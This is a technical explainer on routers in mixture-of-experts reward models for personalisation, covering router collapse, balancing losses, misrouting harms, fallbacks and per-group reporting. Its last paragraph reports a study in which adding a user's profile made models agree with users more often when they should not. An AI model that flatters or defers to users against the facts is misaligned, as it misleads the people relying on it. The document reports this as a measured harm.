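A router can fail in training even when the preference groups are real and its input identifies them. In one-expert collapse, it sends nearly every input to the same expert. In uniform routing, it gives every expert nearly the same weight on every input. The experts can also be redundant, scoring answers almost identically, so choosing among them has little effect. Each of these faults leaves a system that behaves much like a single model, often with normal accuracy, so developers have to check for them specifically.

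### How an early lead grows

When the router and experts are trained jointly under the mixture likelihood that MiCRo uses, each comparison pushes expert $k$ towards the chosen answer with strength $q_k(1-p_k)$, where $p_k$ is the probability the expert gave to that answer and $q_k$ is the expert's responsibility for the comparison. The router's weights then move towards the responsibilities. An expert with a larger weight therefore learns faster, predicts better and gains more weight.

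Suppose everyone prefers the same answer in a comparison, and two untrained experts both give it a probability of 0.5. The router happens to start with weights of 0.60 and 0.40. Because the experts make the same prediction, their responsibilities equal their weights, and the pushes are 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.30 and 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20. The table uses a large step size of 4 to make the effect visible, and sets the router's weights to the new responsibilities after each step.

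| | Weight of expert A | A's probability for the choice | B's probability for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After one step | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| After two steps | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.78 |

On an easy comparison like this one, both experts soon predict well and A's lead stops growing. If A stays better on every input, its lead compounds, because each round multiplies the odds between the experts' weights by the ratio of the two experts' probabilities. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, weights that start equal reach odds of about 100 to 1 after 30 rounds.

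The same feedback also makes experts specialise. If the router's input identifies the user, one expert can become better at predicting the short-answer group's choices while the other becomes better at predicting the detailed-answer group's. Collapse occurs when a single expert becomes better at predicting both groups' choices.

An expert whose weight has become small recovers slowly. The push on its raw score in the router is $q_k - w_k = w_k(p_k/P - 1)$, where $w_k$ is its weight, and $p_k$ and $P$ are the probabilities that the expert and the whole mixture give the choice. If the expert gives the choice 0.9 and the mixture gives it 0.5, the push is 0.4 at a weight of 0.5 but only 0.008 at a weight of 0.01. The softmax shrinks the effect again when it turns the raw score into a weight. *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Xu, Deng and Zeng, 2026) shows that for two experts,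 with a steady advantage for the neglected one, the recovery time is inversely proportional to the neglected expert's starting weight, so an expert starting at 0.001 needs ten times as long as one starting at 0.01.

This model is simpler than a reward model because its experts are free vectors trained towards one common target. Every expert ends up with some weight as long as the experts keep learning, so collapse is temporary in theory. In practice, a training run can easily finish before the collapse reverses.

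### Three measurements

Two entropies distinguish one-expert collapse from uniform routing. For $K$ experts, the routing entropy of an input and the global entropy of a dataset are

$$h(x) = \frac{H(w(x))}{\ln K}, \qquad G = \frac{H(\bar w)}{\ln K}, \qquad H(w) = -\sum_k w_k \ln w_k,$$

where $\bar w$ is the average of the weights over the dataset. Both run from 0 to 1. A router that gives one of five experts 90 percent of the weight and splits the rest evenly has a routing entropy of 0.29.

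Averaging weights over inputs can only spread them out, so the global entropy is never below the average routing entropy. If both are near 0, one expert gets nearly all the weight on every input, and if both are near 1, the router weights all experts about equally. When routing entropy is low and global entropy is high, the router concentrates each input's weight on one or a few experts but uses all of them across inputs.

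Detecting redundant experts requires a third measurement, because neither entropy depends on how the experts score answers. For each pair of experts, the developer correlates their leads $\Delta_i$ and $\Delta_j$, the amounts by which each scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. A correlation near 1 means the two experts are interchangeable.

*Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) converts entropy into an effective number of experts, $e^{H(w(x))}$, averaged over inputs. In an emotion-recognition system, changing the router's conditioning raised this number from 1.88 to 3.25, with no significant change in accuracy. The number would also rise if the router weighted all experts equally, so it needs a second check. In the one run where the study inspected the router's weights for each emotion, one expert dominated three of the four emotions before the change, and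 the emotions were spread over three experts afterwards.

### An audit of reward heads

Wang and colleagues used these measurements in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, the audit that found joint training often fails to separate even known topics. They changed only the training objective. Every mixture had MiCRo's architecture with five heads and a router that received only the prompt. All were trained on the same 36,000 pairs of replies to Reddit posts, with another 1,497 pairs for testing. The researchers grouped 16 of the source forums into four known categories, such as cooking and fiction, and dropped two others whose posts carry telltale prefixes. They did not use these categories in training.

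To the usual mixture likelihood, the researchers added three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(x)\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{balance}} = -\frac{H(\bar w_{\text{batch}})}{\ln K}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{div}} = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{corr}(\Delta_i,\Delta_j)^2.$$

The sparsity term rewards a firm choice on each prompt, the balance term rewards even use of the experts over a batch, and the diversity term penalises correlation between heads. Their coefficients were 0.5, 0.5 and 2.0, respectively.

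With equal coefficients, the first two terms together reward the mutual information between prompt and expert, which is how much knowing the prompt reduces uncertainty about which expert the router will use. It is highest when the router sends each prompt to one expert and uses all experts equally often. But a router could meet both conditions by sorting prompts by length, even if all five heads were identical, because only the diversity term makes the heads differ.

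The audit measured structure by purity and specialisation. Purity is the share of a head's 50 highest-weighted test prompts that belong to its category. Specialisation is the head's accuracy on its category minus the average accuracy of all heads on that category, in percentage points. The results are averages of three runs.

| Objective | Accuracy (%) | Routing entropy | Correlation between heads | Purity (%) | Specialisation |
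|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single head | 70.7 | – | – | – | – |
| Ordinary mixture | 72.9 | 0.996 | 0.594 | 60.8 | −0.43 |
| MiCRo objective | 72.6 | 1.000 | 0.525 | 50.3 | 0.24 |
| With the three extra terms | 70.2 | 0.157 | 0.010 | 84.8 | 5.56 |

The ordinary mixture's heads were no better than average on their own categories, so its router had no useful choice to make. The extra terms fixed this but lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 points. The size of that drop is uncertain, because the ordinary mixture scored only 70.7 percent in a separate single run, with a purity of 74 percent. On preference-700K, with 20 heads, accuracy fell by 1.0 point and specialisation rose from 0.1 to 15.1. With the reward model based on Qwen3-8B, accuracy did not fall.

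The researchers confirmed by intervention that the specialised heads affect decisions. They trained ten heads on RPR with the stated criterion in the prompt, then removed the criterion and raised the weight of the head most associated with it. At full weight, that head corrected more than 60 percent of the choices that the model got wrong without it. Averaged over all the weights tested, the correction rate was 4.2 points higher than for the next-best method. Raising the weight of a random head also changed many decisions, so some of the effect comes simply from having heads that disagree.

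The diversity term squares the correlation between heads, so it penalises opposite preferences as heavily as identical ones. In the sleep example, one head scores the short answer 2 points above the plan, and the other does the reverse, giving a correlation of −1. At a coefficient of 2.0, the penalty is 2 nats, while knowing the user's group saves only 0.368 nats. Training would therefore push the two heads away from the preferences they should represent. Penalising only positive correlations would avoid this, but the audit didn't test that version. Its four categories are topics, which don't have opposite preferences.

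### Twenty-seven runs, four outcomes

Wang and colleagues also trained 27 models, one for each combination of sparsity coefficient (0, 0.5 or 1), balance coefficient (0, 0.5 or 1) and diversity coefficient (0, 1 or 2). The models fall into four groups, and the table gives one example of each.

| Outcome | Runs | Routing entropy | Global entropy | Correlation | Accuracy (%) | Purity (%) | Specialisation |
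|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed, or nearly | 10 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.03 | 71.4 | 46.8 | −0.7 |
| Uniform | 7 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.49 | 71.2 | 43.2 | −0.3 |
| Firm and balanced, but redundant | 4 | 0.087 | 0.984 | 0.78 | 71.4 | 43.2 | 0.1 |
| Healthy | 6 | 0.200 | 0.986 | 0.01 | 69.6 | 85.6 | 5.8 |

Accuracy does not reveal a failed router. All 21 failed runs scored between 70.1 and 71.9 percent, and the six healthy runs scored between 66.2 and 69.6 percent, so a developer who picked the most accurate model would have picked one with a failed router.

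Purity is unreliable too. A nearly collapsed run, with entropies of 0.161 and 0.166, had the highest purity, 92 percent. Purity is based on the 50 prompts that give a head the most weight, however small that weight is, so a head that never gets more than 2 percent can still score high if those prompts share a topic such as cooking. Low correlation doesn't rule out collapse either, as the collapsed run in the table shows. Specialisation did separate the groups, at 3.3 or more in every healthy run and 1.4 or less in every other run.

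The healthy runs in the grid are exactly those with a positive sparsity coefficient, a balance coefficient at least as large, and a positive diversity coefficient. The entropy formulas help explain this pattern. Early in training, the router treats all prompts alike, so its routing entropy and global entropy are equal. The two terms then add up to that entropy multiplied by (sparsity coefficient − balance coefficient). If the sparsity coefficient is larger, the router can lower the loss by moving every prompt towards the same expert. Each combination had only one run, so the pattern is a starting point for tuning.

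The sparsity term may also explain part of the healthy runs' lower accuracy, because it rewards a firm choice even when the prompt gives no basis for one. Suppose a router can't tell two equal groups apart, and one head gives the short answer a probability of 0.7 while the other gives it 0.3. Weighting the heads equally gives a loss of 0.693, while picking one gives 0.780. Picking one raises the loss by 0.087 nats but gains 0.5 from the sparsity term, so training favours a guess that is wrong half the time. Such a router should weight the heads equally. It needs better information about the user, and the sparsity term hides that need.

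### Why MiCRo's router can come out uniform

In its first stage, MiCRo (Shen et al.) subtracts an entropy term, $0.5\,H(w(x))$, from the loss, which is the opposite sign to the audit's sparsity term. This prevents collapse, but it rewards spreading the weight across experts on every prompt, when preventing collapse only requires spreading it on average over the dataset.

The entropy term has a stronger effect when the heads make similar predictions. Suppose 70 percent of the people who send a certain prompt belong to the short-answer group. If the two heads predict 0.9 and 0.1, the best weight for the short-answer head is 0.70 without the entropy term and 0.61 with it. If they predict 0.6 and 0.4, the best weight without the term is still 0.70, but with it the weight falls to 0.515, which gives a routing entropy of 0.999. The heads barely differ early in training, so the entropy term dominates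 then and keeps the weights nearly equal. Each head therefore gets a similar share of every prompt and has little chance to specialise.

The audit measured a routing entropy of 1.000 for the MiCRo objective, but the MiCRo paper shows heatmaps in which different prompts activate different heads. These results can both be correct. The heatmaps show example prompts from RPR, where the training labels conflict sharply and some heads score responses in nearly opposite ways, so choosing between heads is more useful. An entropy that rounds to 1.000 also allows small differences between weights. With five heads, one weight could be 0.212 and the other four 0.197, and a heatmap with a narrow colour scale would show that pattern clearly.

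The entropy term isn't the only cause of uniform routing, since the ordinary mixture in the audit reached 0.996 without it. MiCRo's second stage can make routing selective again by retraining the router on nearly one-hot targets, but it can't repair redundant heads, because the heads are frozen by then.

### Balancing losses, biases and noise

The standard defence against one-expert collapse comes from token routing. Shazeer and colleagues sum each expert's weights over a batch and penalise the squared coefficient of variation of these sums, a measure of how unequal they are. Later systems mostly use

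$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{load}} = K\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k\,\bar w_k,$$

where $f_k$ is the share of inputs the router sends to expert $k$ and $\bar w_k$ is the expert's average weight. *MoELoRA* (2024) applies this loss to LoRA adapters. Its value is 1 when the experts are equally busy and 1.64 when two experts split the inputs 90 to 10. *PrefMoE*, the reward model for robot movements, instead penalises $\sum_k(\bar w_k - 1/K)^2$.

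These losses are also minimized when the router gives every expert the same weight on every input, so they discourage collapse but do not prevent uniform routing or redundant experts.

Using all experts equally is a questionable goal even for ordinary language models. *OLMoE* (2024), an open mixture-of-experts model, trained better with a load-balancing loss, but its developers wanted to remove the loss eventually because it forces the model to use all experts about equally. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) adds that a strong balancing loss can conflict with specialisation and harm the main task.

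The objection is stronger for preference groups of unequal size. Suppose 90 percent of users belong to the short-answer group, the router recognises both groups perfectly, and the experts predict 0.9 and 0.1. Sending a short-answer user to the wrong expert adds 1.76 nats to the prediction loss. For the first such mistake, the audit's balance term falls by 1.58 nats at a coefficient of 0.5, slightly too little to offset the increase. At a coefficient of 1.0, it falls by 3.17 nats. With the experts held fixed, the router would then misroute users until the smaller group's expert handled 23 percent of all users, and one short-answer user in seven would get the wrong expert. With the usual load-balancing loss, at its common coefficient of 0.01, the reduction is at most 0.03.

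A developer who knows roughly how large each group is can avoid this conflict by replacing $1/K$ in *PrefMoE*'s formula with each group's estimated share of users.

Another method balances the experts without a loss term. The router adds a bias $b_k$ to each expert's raw score before choosing the top $k$, and after each batch changes it by

$$b_k \leftarrow b_k + u\,\mathrm{sign}(\bar c - c_k),$$

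where $c_k$ is the number of inputs the expert received, $\bar c$ is the average over experts and $u$ is a small step. At $u = 0.001$, a gap of 0.5 between an overused and an underused expert closes in 250 batches. *Each Rank Could be an Expert* (2025) uses this rule for LoRA adapters. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) found the bias harder to adjust with a softmax router, because the gap between two experts' weights then also depends on the other experts' scores. It made each change proportional to the imbalance instead. Here too, unequal groups require a different target for each expert in place of $\bar c$.

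Shazeer and colleagues add random noise to the raw scores before the top-k choice, so that neglected experts are sometimes chosen and keep learning. If two experts score 1.0 and 0.5 and the noise on each has a standard deviation of 1, the lower-scoring one still ranks first 36 percent of the time. The audit used two related methods, jitter noise and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the router during training (20 percent here). Even so, ten of the 27 runs collapsed or nearly collapsed. Noise is less useful for a soft router, which already trains every expert a little on every input.

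Balancing losses can also reduce the effect of a user's identity on routing. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) proves in a simplified model that a load-balancing loss makes the router ignore whatever the inputs in a batch have in common. In a router like CUMA's, every token from one user comes with the same profile vector. If a batch contains only a few users, the loss therefore weakens the influence of their profiles on routing, so batches should mix many users.

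### Lopsided weights among LoRA adapters

Global statistics can look normal even when each input depends on a single adapter. *ReMix* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports this in MixLoRA, a baseline in CUMA's experiments, during training on school mathematics problems. It measures the effective number of adapters as $1/\sum_k w_k^2$, which is 1 for a one-hot router and 8 for eight equal weights. For the most lopsided weights in the last layer, this number fell from about 4 at the start of training to 1 by step 1,000 and did not recover. This differs from one-expert collapse because the dominant adapter could vary from input to input.

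The paper also includes a theorem that such lopsidedness is likely from the outset, but its numerical example is unrealistic. In the example, the router's initial parameters have a variance of 1 and its input has 1,024 numbers, so the raw scores have a standard deviation of 32. With a common initialisation variance of 2/1,024, the standard deviation is 1.4. The theorem's upper limit on the effective number of adapters then exceeds the actual number, eight, so the theorem no longer shows that lopsidedness is likely, and the measurements during training are better evidence.

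ReMix gives every active adapter the same fixed weight. This provides no gradient for the router, so Qiu and colleagues train it by reinforcement learning. For each training example, they sample several selections of adapters and make those with below-average loss more likely. On Llama 3 8B, ReMix averaged 60.8 percent over mathematics, coding and general knowledge, compared with 57.4 for MixLoRA and 58.0 for the best baseline, a single adapter with different scaling. On mathematics, four active adapters of rank 8 scored 64.2 percent, while one adapter of rank 32 scored 59.2.

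Those gains come from tasks where several adapters can contribute to one correct answer. But a user who clearly belongs to a preference group, such as one that prefers short answers, needs that group's adapter, and equal weights would give another group just as much influence over the answer. One dominant adapter per input is a fault only if the developer intended to blend adapters. Otherwise, the other active adapters waste computation, and the system could use hard routing instead.

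### What routing weights reveal about an expert

Once routing is firm and balanced, a developer will want to know what each expert represents. The audit labeled each head using the 20 prompts where its weight was largest. Labels such as "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem" describe the prompts a head receives but not the answers it scores highly.

The follow-up paper, *Beyond Routing Weights*, describes each head by the pairs of answers to which it contributes most, a measure that depends on the head's scores as well as its routing weight. It also applies the sparsity, balance and diversity terms to these contributions. On the Reddit data, one head then favoured concise, specific recommendations over long lists and explanations, while another favoured detailed advice from experience over brief replies. These differences in taste resemble those between the two groups in the sleep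 example, but the router still received only the prompt, so it could not send a user who likes brevity to the concise head.

The paper compared choosing examples by a head's contribution with choosing them by its weight, using the same trained model. A head agreed with the full model's decision on 93.4 percent of examples where its contribution was large and 77.9 percent where its weight was large. Some of this difference is automatic, because a head that contributes a lot tends to settle the decision. Removing the head tests its influence more directly, and this changed about the same share of decisions in both sets, 7.9 percent for large contributions and 8.3 percent for large weights.

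Removing heads one at a time can also reveal redundancy. Without any of the extra loss terms, removing a head changed only 0.02 percent of decisions, even though heads agreed with the full model 99.8 percent of the time. Duplicate labels can also indicate redundancy. On preference-700K, three of the 20 heads received the same description, exact adherence to the requested output format.

In the follow-up's tests on the Reddit data, a head trained with the audit's terms was 5.1 points more accurate than the others on its top prompts when there were five heads, but 0.4 points less accurate when there were 20. The audit's own recipe may therefore stop working as experts are added, so a developer who adds them has to repeat the checks.

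Routers that choose experts at every token are even harder to interpret. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* studied such routers in large language models, where tokens with similar internal states go to similar experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compared the experts that handled different solutions to competition mathematics problems. Two models' solutions to the same problem shared only about 60 percent of their most-used experts, roughly the same as one model's solutions to two different problems.

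A model can also use different experts to process a prompt than to generate an answer. In gpt-oss-20b, an exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated the same experts in the later layers while the model processed them, but the patterns diverged once it began to answer. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers raised the loss on prompts by less than 10 percent but did much more harm on answers. None of these routers received information about a user, so the results don't apply to a gate that chooses once per person. For a system like CUMA, though, they mean that expert use recorded only on prompts may be misleading.

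### A checking procedure

The following checks need only the router's weights, the experts' scores and a held-out set of comparisons from many users.

1. Compute the average routing entropy and the global entropy. For a router that chooses at every token, do this separately for each layer and include the tokens of written answers.
2. If both entropies are near 0, one expert has taken over. Set the balance coefficient at least as high as the sparsity coefficient and train again from the start, since a neglected expert may take too long to recover.
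3. If both are near 1, find out whether the router's input can distinguish the users at all, for instance by training a simple classifier on users whose group is known. If the classifier fails, change the input. If it succeeds, remove any term that rewards entropy on single inputs, then try a small sparsity term.
4. If routing is firm and the experts are all in use, correlate their leads. In the audit's grid, this correlation was at most 0.07 in healthy runs and at least 0.74 in redundant ones, but other data may need a different threshold. A strongly negative correlation is what two opposed groups should produce.
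5. Compare each expert's share of the traffic with the estimated size of its group. For groups of 90 and 10 percent, the correct global entropy is 0.47, so a value near 1 means that the balancing is too strong.
6. Remove each expert in turn and count the decisions that change. If almost none do, merge the expert with the one it most resembles and repeat the measurements.
7. Train with at least three random seeds, and match experts between runs by how they score the same pairs of answers.

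## Measuring routing errors and limiting their harm

A router can assign prompts decisively, distribute them evenly across clearly different experts, and still serve some users badly. It may have inferred the wrong group, the right group's expert may be weak, or the user may want something that no expert provides. Better information about the user fixes only the first problem, so a developer has to find out which one is occurring.

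### Telling the faults apart

Counting wrong assignments requires knowing users' true groups, which nobody observes directly but which can be estimated for users with long records. Suppose each test user has made 60 choices. The router receives the first 5, as it would for a fairly new user. The next 30 show which expert predicts that user best, and the last 25 measure how well each expert serves them. The last two sets have to stay separate because an expert picked for its score on some choices will look too good on those same choices.

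The developer then needs one table showing how often the gate sends each true group to each expert, and another showing how well each expert serves each group. In *When Personalization Harms Performance*, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) compute the second kind of table for medical prediction models by measuring a group's error as if its members had reported belonging to each of the other groups. The table below combines both for an invented sleep assistant with two experts. Apart from the second column, the entries are percentages of satisfied users.

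| What users want | Share sent to short-answer expert | Short-answer expert | Detailed expert | This router | Perfect routing | Shared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short answer | 60% | 80 | 40 | 64 | 80 | 65 |
| A detailed plan | 5% | 40 | 60 | 59 | 60 | 65 |
| Questions before any advice | 50% | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 50 |

Wrong assignments lower the short-answer group's score by 16 points. The detailed-answer group almost always gets its own expert, but that expert is worse than the shared model, so more accurate routing would add only 1 point. People who want the assistant to ask questions first do equally badly with both experts. Training a new head only on their choices would show whether they need their own expert. They do if the head predicts their held-out choices well, but if it fails too, their choices are too few or too inconsistent to support one.

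Perfect routing must mean choosing one expert per user or per kind of request. Picking the best expert for each comparison in hindsight gives a meaningless ceiling, because with five heads that guess at random, at least one is right 97 percent of the time. The best-head figures for MiCRo avoid this problem because Shen and colleagues picked one head for each quality. On RPR, better routing could add up to 10 points, and the heads or the labels account for the other 8 points missing from a perfect score.

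Choosing the wrong expert does no harm when the experts agree. Wu and Lu, who route by reliability, use this by identifying the pairs on which two reward models behave differently. If two experts agree on 80 percent of pairs, choosing the wrong one can change at most 20 percent of decisions.

### Weights and ability in the 2026 audit

In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang and colleagues investigated why their specialised heads lost accuracy. In one run with five heads on Reddit questions, they compared each head's accuracy with its average weight. The table gives accuracy as a percentage, with the average weight in brackets.

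| Category | Head with the largest weight | Most accurate head | Whole mixture | Single-head model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 65.8 (36) | 69.5 (24) | 70.5 | 77.6 |
| Professional | 67.5 (55) | 68.8 (25) | 70.3 | 74.7 |
| Cooking | 68.4 (68) | the same head | 66.4 | 66.8 |
| Fiction | 68.3 (51) | the same head | 71.3 | 70.4 |

On academic and professional questions, the gate does not give the strongest head the largest weight. Accuracy falls below the single-head model by 7.1 points on academic questions and 4.4 points on professional ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that the drop comes from imperfect routing rather than a limit on what the experts can represent.

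Their figures don't support that conclusion, because weak experts are at least as likely a cause as bad routing. Sending every academic question to the strongest head would give 69.5 percent, a point below the mixture and 8 points below the single head. On professional questions, the two leading heads differ by 5 answers out of 384.

The academic category may also be too broad for this test. It covers seven forums, from physics to philosophy, and the router sent an example question about electrons mainly to one head and one about Eastern and Western philosophy mainly to another. A head that is good only at philosophy would score poorly on the category average even if the router used it correctly. Scoring each head on each forum would show whether this is happening.

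The size of the loss is also uncertain. The changes in the four categories average a drop of 4.0 points when weighted by the number of questions, but the same table reports an overall drop of 0.9 points. The overall figure is consistent with the audit's other runs, so the single head's category scores may be too high.

The follow-up, *Beyond Routing Weights*, contains a clearer case of weak experts. Wang and colleagues trained 20 heads on Reddit data with the audit's method. The whole mixture scored 70.4 percent. On the prompts where a head had its largest weights, it was right 52.2 percent of the time on average, barely above chance. That was only 0.07 points better than the other heads, so moving prompts between heads like these would achieve little.

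### Training with the wrong groups

Errors can also enter before any routing takes place, when the developer sorts the training users into groups. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, tested how much this matters. Ordinary GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method used for CUMA, compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt. Personalized GRPO compares it with the past rewards of the user's group $p$:

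$$\tilde A = \frac{R - \mu_p}{\sigma_p},$$

where $\mu_p$ and $\sigma_p$ are the running mean and standard deviation of that group's rewards. A reward of 0.5 then counts as good for a group that averages 0.3 and as bad for one that averages 0.8.

The main test used MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings by about 6,000 people. Qwen3-8B had to pick, from a short list, the film a user watched next. The researchers used k-means clustering to sort users into ten groups by age, gender and occupation. When they assigned users to ten groups at random instead, the gain over ordinary GRPO disappeared. They then replaced a growing share of the k-means labels with random ones.

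| Labels replaced | Accuracy (%) | Gap between best and worst served groups (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7 | 11.3 |
| 25% | 75.2 | 11.7 |
| 50% | 74.3 | 12.0 |
| 75% | 73.9 | 18.7 |
| All | 72.0 | 18.4 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 71.9 | 12.5 |

With 75 percent of labels replaced, average accuracy is still 2 points above ordinary GRPO, but the gap between groups is 6 points wider. A developer who checked only the average would have kept this model. About a third of the labels were still correct, because a replacement drawn at random from ten groups is right a tenth of the time.

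Wang, Peters and colleagues write that the gap moves back towards the level of ordinary GRPO as noise increases, but 18.4 is far from 12.5. They also equate fully random labels with putting everyone in one group, yet their one-group run had a gap of 10.1 points. The gap depends on only two of the ten groups, and the paper gives no error range, so chance may explain part of the jump between 50 and 75 percent.

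This experiment has no router or separate experts. The group label affects only how training scales the rewards. At test time, a single policy receives the user's profile and viewing history, so misrouting can't occur. The results show that training tolerates many wrong labels on average, but they don't show what happens to a user whom a router sends to the wrong expert.

### When routing pays

Suppose the right expert satisfies a user 80 percent of the time, the wrong one 40 percent and a shared model 65 percent. A router with accuracy $a$ satisfies $0.8a + 0.4(1-a)$ of users, which exceeds 0.65 only if $a$ is above 62.5 percent. In general, with satisfaction $r$ for the right expert, $w$ for the wrong one and $s$ for the shared model, routing pays when

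$$a > \frac{s-w}{r-w}.$$

Now suppose that 90 percent of users belong to a majority group, and that the router classifies majority users correctly 98 percent of the time but minority users only half the time. Its overall accuracy is 93 percent, far above the threshold, and overall satisfaction rises from 65 to 77 percent. Satisfaction is 79 percent among majority users but 60 percent among minority users, which is lower than it would be with the shared model.

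That comparison assumes the shared model serves both groups equally well. A model trained on everyone's choices usually leans towards the majority. If it satisfied 68 percent of the majority and 38 percent of the minority, its average would be 65 percent, but the router's 60 percent would be a large improvement for the minority. The developer therefore has to measure the shared model separately for each group before deciding whether routing harms anyone.

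### Falling back to a shared model

A router can fall back to the shared model when no group is probable enough. In the example, it should use an expert only when its estimated probability that the user belongs to that expert's group is above 62.5 percent. These probabilities must be calibrated, which requires a held-out set of users whose groups the developer knows.

A fallback of this kind may not help the minority. The router labels 93.2 percent of users as majority, and 94.6 percent of those labels are correct. It labels the other 6.8 percent as minority, and 74 percent of those are correct. If these are its only two confidence levels, both are above the threshold, so nobody gets the shared model and the minority stays at 60 percent. The router is perfectly calibrated here, but it cannot distinguish misplaced minority users from majority users without new information.

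Uncertainty alone is also not enough to decide when to fall back. *Signed Rescue Routing* (2026) covers systems in which a small model passes some questions to a larger one. It points out that a rule based on the small model's uncertainty ignores the harm of overwriting a correct answer, and that the larger model may fail on the same questions. Its router instead predicts the difference between the two models' results. A preference router could do the same by comparing each expert with the shared model on the same held-out choices, although the developer would have to run both.

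With LoRA adapters, falling back to the base model needs no extra storage because the base model is already in memory. CultureManager does this when its router outputs "Others". But Zhang and colleagues tested the router only on texts that belonged to a listed culture, so its high accuracy doesn't show whether it can detect when no adapter fits.

Another option is to pass uncertain comparisons to a stronger model, as in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025). Uncertain comparisons tend to be harder, and they took longer than randomly chosen ones (540 seconds versus 361 at one setting). A stronger judge also can't infer a preference that its input doesn't reveal.

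### Asking the user

The assistant can get the missing information by asking the user. Suppose it asks every new user whether they prefer short or detailed answers, and the reply identifies the group 95 percent of the time. Both groups then reach 78 percent satisfaction. If the interruption lowers satisfaction by 3 points on one request and the answer serves ten requests, net satisfaction is 77.7 percent. The minority gains almost 18 points, the majority loses 1.5, and the overall average rises slightly. Asking before every request would subtract the full 3 points each time, leaving the average lower than if the assistant never asked.

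*Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (2026) reaches a similar judgement about a deployed voice assistant. Sending a request to the wrong function can trigger an intrusive action and drive users away, while a clarifying question adds one more turn. It therefore recommends weighting errors by their severity instead of minimising their number.

Some preferences can be learned only by asking. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate mobile phones, separates details that an agent could infer from the user's history from those it could not. The paper labels the errors in 79 tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 failed and 96 that Qwen3.8-27B failed. In a "missed inference", the agent never considers a preference that the history reveals. In a "wrong inference", it misreads the history. In a "silent guess", it fills in a detail that only the user could have supplied. More history could help with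 the inferences, but avoiding a silent guess requires asking the user. The two models made similar mixes of errors, which suggests that training agents to work without interruption encourages these errors.

### Letting users see and change their group

Wang, Peters and colleagues recommend that users be able to see their assigned group, change it and opt out of personalisation. In the example above, half of the minority starts with the wrong expert. If one in four of these users corrects the setting, the router's accuracy for the minority rises to 62.5 percent, and the group is as satisfied as it would be with the shared model. If half of them do, the minority's satisfaction reaches 70 percent, and in neither case does the majority's satisfaction fall.

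The control works only if users understand what they are changing. They have no reason to switch if they are told only "you are in group 7", so they need a description such as "you usually get short answers". Such descriptions are easy to write for groups based on a stated taste but harder for reward heads learned from anonymous choices, which may not correspond to any taste a person would recognise. The assistant could instead occasionally show an answer from another expert and ask which one the user prefers. This requires generating an extra answer, but it reaches people who would never open a settings page.

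A correction should also outrank the router's later inferences. Otherwise, a few ambiguous choices could move the user back.

Suriyakumar and colleagues prove that people have no reason to hide or misstate their group if every group does at least as well with its own predictions as with a generic model or any other group's predictions. If a group does worse, its members have a reason to give false information. So when many people switch away from an expert, the expert, rather than the router, may need fixing.

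### Reporting results for each group

The two conditions in that proof also serve as a practical test, which requires training only one additional model, the generic one. Suriyakumar and colleagues applied it to a model that screens for sleep apnoea. Adding age and sex reduced the overall error across 1,152 patients from 20.4 to 19.4 percent. For women under 30, the error fell from 38.1 to 26.8 percent. But giving this information led to worse predictions for men under 30, whose error rose from 23.9 to 26.7 percent, and for women over 60, whose error rose from 19.3 to 21.9 percent.

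An invented example in the paper shows how this can happen. Young men and older women all have a condition, while young women and older men do not. A generic model predicts that nobody has it and makes 50 errors among 101 people. A model that adds one effect for age and another for sex makes 24 errors, but all on young women, for whom the generic model was always right. A router that adds separate scores for each attribute can misplace an entire group in the same way. A hidden layer lets the router treat combinations of attributes differently, if there is enough data on each.

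Such results are hard to interpret when groups are small. The apnoea data included only 49 men under 30, so their increase of 2.8 points amounts to one or two people, although the paper reports that the harm also appeared on test data. Five groups require 5 comparisons with the shared model and 20 between experts, and some will look bad by chance. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest a significance test that corrects for the number of comparisons. However, the hypotheses printed in the paper have the sign reversed, so rejecting the null hypothesis as written would show that a group gains rather than loses.

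Two methods with nearly the same average score can differ widely in how evenly they perform across groups. On MovieLens, Poddar and colleagues' variational method averaged 75.3 percent and Personalized GRPO 75.7 percent, but the gap between the best- and worst-served groups was 23.2 points for the variational method and 11.3 points for Personalized GRPO.

### Profiles applied where they don't belong

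A correct assignment can also do harm by making a user's profile affect answers to unrelated questions. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that answered a basic question about gross domestic product by mentioning the user's background as a retired police officer and comparing GDP to crime statistics. Other answers turned a neutral explanation into budgeting advice for an intern, or added unrequested mental health suggestions. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), a fine-tuned model framed a question about hazardous incidents around the user's interest in *Barbie*.

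*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) measured a more serious effect, how often models agree with a user when they should not. Adding the user's own profile raised the rate from 16.6 to 21.7 percent on factual questions and from 18.9 to 30.5 percent on questions about the nature of AI. Across all questions, somebody else's profile raised the rate by only 0.35 points, which was not statistically significant. This harm would not appear in a table of routing errors, because the user's own profile would be counted as the correct choice.

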